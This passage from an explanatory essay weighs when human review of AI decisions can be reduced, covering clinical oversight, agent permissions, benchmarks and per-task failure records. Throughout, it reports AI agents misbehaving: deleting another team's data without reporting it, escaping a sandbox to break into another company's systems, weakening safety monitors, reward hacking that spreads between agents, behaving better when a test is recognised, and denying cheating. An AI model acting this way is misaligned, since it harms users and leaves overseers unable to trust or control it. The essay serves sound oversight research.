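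The American Medical Association (AMA) takes the other side. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The AMA's written position, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), is less absolute. It keeps clinical judgement and accountability with doctors, but gives them the job of helping to define where human oversight remains essential, which implies that it may not be essential everywhere. The AMA has also called for risk-based FDA oversight to protect its members' patients, meaning stricter rules where mistakes would do more harm.

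The association's case is strongest on accountability. If a doctor approves a wrong prescription, the patient knows whom to hold responsible, while liability for an autonomous system's mistakes is largely unsettled. Doctors can also notice things that never reach the software. But the framework states principles without giving measurements to show that review catches enough errors, or an error rate at which doctors could review less. The association also has an interest in the outcome, because it represents people whose work is at stake. BMJ Future Health (2026) criticises the wider habit, shared by regulators in several places, of treating a clinician in the loop as a sufficient safeguard.

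A regulator could combine risk-based oversight with delegated autonomy by requiring review for chemotherapy but not for a routine refill. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that a telemedicine lobby group wants a version of this, in which manufacturers are accountable for their products and change control plans cover updates. The harder disagreement is over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Emanuel and colleagues fear that patients will miss the benefits of better software, while the AMA fears that the software's mistakes will harm patients.

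A hospital can narrow that disagreement while doctors still review everything. It can record the AI's first answer, the doctor's final decision and what later happened to the patient, then have other doctors judge a random sample without knowing which answer came from the AI. This gives the hospital its own estimates of q, s and f. If most overrides are mistakes and few errors get caught, compulsory review is making care worse for that task in that hospital.

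## Software agents whose reliability varies by task and setting

A single error rate describes a software agent poorly because the agent may do tasks as different as repairing a website and sorting a company's invoices. A hospital can estimate how often an AI's diagnoses are wrong because the AI makes the same kind of decision for every patient.

Agents are language models with access to other software. They can work independently for minutes or hours, using tools and trying again when something fails, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why customers can't pay by card. The agent reads the website's code, changes a line, runs a test, reads the error message and changes another line. After twenty minutes it has taken 60 actions, any of which could have broken something.

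### Permission to act

The shop owner can require action after approval, where the agent asks before every action. This works badly with 60 requests in 20 minutes, because someone who has clicked "yes" 50 times is unlikely to read the next request closely.

Giving permission by type of action causes fewer interruptions. The agent might read files and run tests freely but have to ask before it deletes anything, sends an email or spends money. However, two actions of the same type can have very different consequences. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A rule that let the agent delete files in that storage would have allowed the deletion.

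The owner can also let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted workspace such as a copy of the website that isn't connected to the live one. Mistakes there don't affect the live site, so the owner only has to review the finished change before it goes live. OpenAI lists sandboxing among the safeguards for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. But this protection fails if the agent can get out of the sandbox. InternetUA (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

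### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually with automatic scoring. Its score predicts an agent's performance only on similar tasks, but users can ask for anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took the tasks for its *Research Update* (2025) from open-source software projects. It was confident that agents could solve them without extra context because those projects' developers discuss their work in public. The same agent could do worse in a company, where only a colleague may know why a certain file should be left alone.

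Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can score. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a field report by OpenAI and academic partners, which found that agents can update and speed up old scientific programs but cannot judge whether the science is right. A computer can easily check that a faster program gives the same output as the old one, but an expert has to decide whether that output makes scientific sense. As a result, much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

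A score also goes out of date when a developer replaces the model, which happens every few months. New models can make the benchmarks less useful too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### The same agents on different research tasks

OpenAI has studied the tasks that its own researchers give to agents, which are closer to ordinary use than a benchmark. It published its latest estimates in November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

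| Task | Period in 2026 | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

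Suppose a laboratory gives its agents equal numbers of monitoring and model-serving tasks, and they complete 52% overall. If the laboratory stops supervising agents once they complete half of all their tasks unaided, it will stop supervising the model-serving tasks, where three attempts in four fail. If it requires 70% overall, it will keep supervising the monitoring tasks, even though the agents' completion rate on those tasks alone meets that threshold.

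Even a 79% completion rate is not enough to justify leaving an agent without supervision, because it doesn't show what happens when the agent fails. In a hypothetical comparison, a serving agent fails 75 of 100 tasks, but automatic tests catch 74 of the failures, so one faulty change reaches users. A monitoring agent fails 21 of 100 tasks, and in 15 of those it reports that a broken training run is healthy. The monitoring agent completes about three times as many tasks but has 15 times as many undetected failures.

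The doubling from 23% to 46% may also exaggerate how much the agents improved because, as OpenAI cautioned, researchers might have changed what they delegated. For example, agents that complete 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones would complete 24% of all tasks when one-fifth are easy and 45% when half are. Delegating a larger share of easy tasks could therefore produce a rise of this size on its own, although the agents probably improved as well.

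The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the method used for an earlier set of estimates. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the results excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Excluding them can greatly affect the measured success rate. For example, if agents complete 46% of 700 clear cases and another 300 are uncertain, the true rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI has since updated the method.

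The September edition also reported that in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months, a human had to intervene at least once. As with Tesla's safety monitors, a success rate that includes this help overstates what the agent would achieve without it.

People may be supervising agents less closely even where nobody has decided they should. By October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent eight hours a day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of the agents' work. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement.

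### What experienced users delegate

People who use agents a lot appear to give them harder work. Virtualization Review (2026) reports on a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which intensive users ran longer and more complex tasks than occasional users and were more likely to run several agents at once. The study compares different people, so it doesn't prove that experience leads people to delegate more. The intensive users may have had more demanding jobs from the start. But OpenAI's September figures, which follow one organisation over time, also show a move towards longer and higher-level tasks between January and August.

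When an agent does well, users may give it harder tasks, and this distribution shift makes its earlier record an unreliable guide to its performance. An accountant might let an agent categorise receipts for a month, find no errors and then ask it to prepare a tax return, even though accuracy with receipts is little evidence of accuracy with tax returns.

### Consistency, wording and severity

An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time, because language models usually choose their output partly at random. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks on average. Agent A always completes the same 60% and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If p is the chance of completing a task on one attempt, the chance of completing it k times in a row is pᵏ. Over five attempts at each task, agent A succeeds every time on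 60% of the tasks, and agent B does so on about 8% (0.6⁵).

Agent A is easier to trust with less review because a company can learn which tasks it handles and stop checking its work on those. Agent B could fail on any task. It can still be useful where checking takes little effort, since the chance that at least one of its five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A test that runs each task only once can't distinguish the two agents.

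Users also phrase the same request in different ways. To measure how well an agent handles rewording, a tester can ask ten people to write the request in their own words, run the agent on each version, and publish the worst result alongside the average.

Errors also differ in severity. Suppose one agent fails 10% of its tasks and each failure takes ten minutes to fix, an average of one minute lost per task. Another fails only 1% of its tasks, but one in ten of its failures destroys two eight-hour days of work, and the rest take ten minutes to fix. The second agent fails a tenth as often, but its failures waste slightly more time on average, 1.05 minutes per task (0.9% of 10 minutes plus 0.1% of 960 minutes).

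An agent can also do damage while completing its task, which a completion rate alone would not show. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

### From working alone to working in a group

An agent that follows the rules when working alone may break them after seeing other agents do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and main outcome in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

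Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and to explain the problem if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it used either forbidden method to make the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions from the previous round, which showed whether software had accepted or rejected each one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

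The jump from 7% to 94% combines two changes, both of which had large effects. The team agents were shown the record, and their instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, a sentence that a company might easily include in its own instructions. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record and no such sentence. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, the first one raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

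Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate helped more if the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before acceptance.

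The 94% figure comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which accounted for about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but no agent cheated on the second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the experiments don't show how often cheating would spread in ordinary office work.

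In a smaller experiment, *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a codebase and ran Anthropic's agent Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work rather than through the code. Vaid's results for Claude suggest instead that this family of models copies less, and Mawer's experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

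Cheating has also spread among agents without a researcher planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents that browsed it for good technique also found fraudulent proofs. In such cases, it can be hard to tell how much the sharing contributed. In another incident, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the message board where exploits circulated unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted records avoid that problem because the experimenter decided what each agent saw.

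A company that tested its agents one at a time should test them again before letting them share work. It should count the results by team rather than by agent, because agents that copy one another, like test cases from the same clinic, do not provide independent results.

### Differences between models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages each model's results over 25 scenarios and runs each version of a scenario five times. The table also includes results that Faisal and InternetUA reported.

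| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three Google models' average cheating rates range from 8% to 63%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. The averages can also hide differences between scenarios. An agent that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would average 4%, close to the figure for the two Claude models, but a company whose work resembled that one scenario would see it cheat constantly.

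Which models cheat least also depends on the test. OpenAI's latest model cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios, but in Vaid's experiments every OpenAI model copied cheats that had been accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. Vaid tested older OpenAI models, which may explain part of the difference. Vaid also cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

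A newer model can be less safe than an older one. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than two older OpenAI models. When a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the error rate may change even if the user's tasks and instructions stay the same. This resembles the software update that changed how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, except that the new model may differ from the old one in every task at once.

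### When behaviour differs between tests and use

Models can sometimes tell a test from real use by cues such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a dilemma that rarely comes up at work. If an agent follows the rules more closely when it notices these cues, the test will understate its error rate. The test can also overstate the error rate, if the agent takes a risk in an obvious simulation that it would not take on a live system.

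Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but never in a test it can recognise. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three would correctly put the error rate on such tests below 0.03%, but the rate in real use would be more than 60 times that limit.

Checking a random sample of real work gives better evidence, provided that nothing reveals to the agent which tasks people will check, but reviewers may find a mistake only after it has done harm. Testers can also rerun old requests with the original files in a sandbox. This is safer but may leave cues that the task is a test, such as out-of-date timestamps.

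Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor substitute for checking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that, in a test by the AI Security Institute, all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most did not admit it when asked.

### A record for each kind of task

Before a company reduces its review of an agent, it should have a record of the agent's real work, divided by type of task. For each task, the record would need:

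- the worst damage that a mistake could do, and whether anyone could undo it;
- the model version, its instructions, its permissions and the tools it could use;
- whether the agent worked alone or could see other agents' work;
- each human intervention, and what would probably have happened without it;
- the result, as judged by a person or by a test hidden from the agent, with uncertain results left in the count;
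- whether the agent reported its own failures, and how much they cost to repair.

The company should also decide in advance what failure rate it will accept for each type of task. If the limit is 1% for serious undetected failures, the company would need about 300 checked tasks with no such failure, by the rule of three. A team that delegates 20 tasks of that type a week would need 15 weeks, and by then its supplier may have replaced the model.

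The company can shorten this wait by pooling records from teams that do the same work with the same model and instructions. It can also accept weaker evidence where mistakes are easy to reverse. Sixty tasks without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5%, which might be acceptable for drafts in a sandbox but not for changes to a payment system. The company could then reduce review in stages, as in Utah's plan, and the agent could still pass unfamiliar requests to a person, as a classifier does when its confidence is low.

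When a new model arrives, the company can rerun the recorded tasks in a sandbox within days and compare the results with the old model's. That would reveal many of the tasks on which the new model is worse, but not how it behaves on live systems. People should therefore check all of its finished work for a while, starting with the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm. An agent that monitors training runs might soon regain permission to restart a stalled run, while an engineer would still have to approve its code for serving models.
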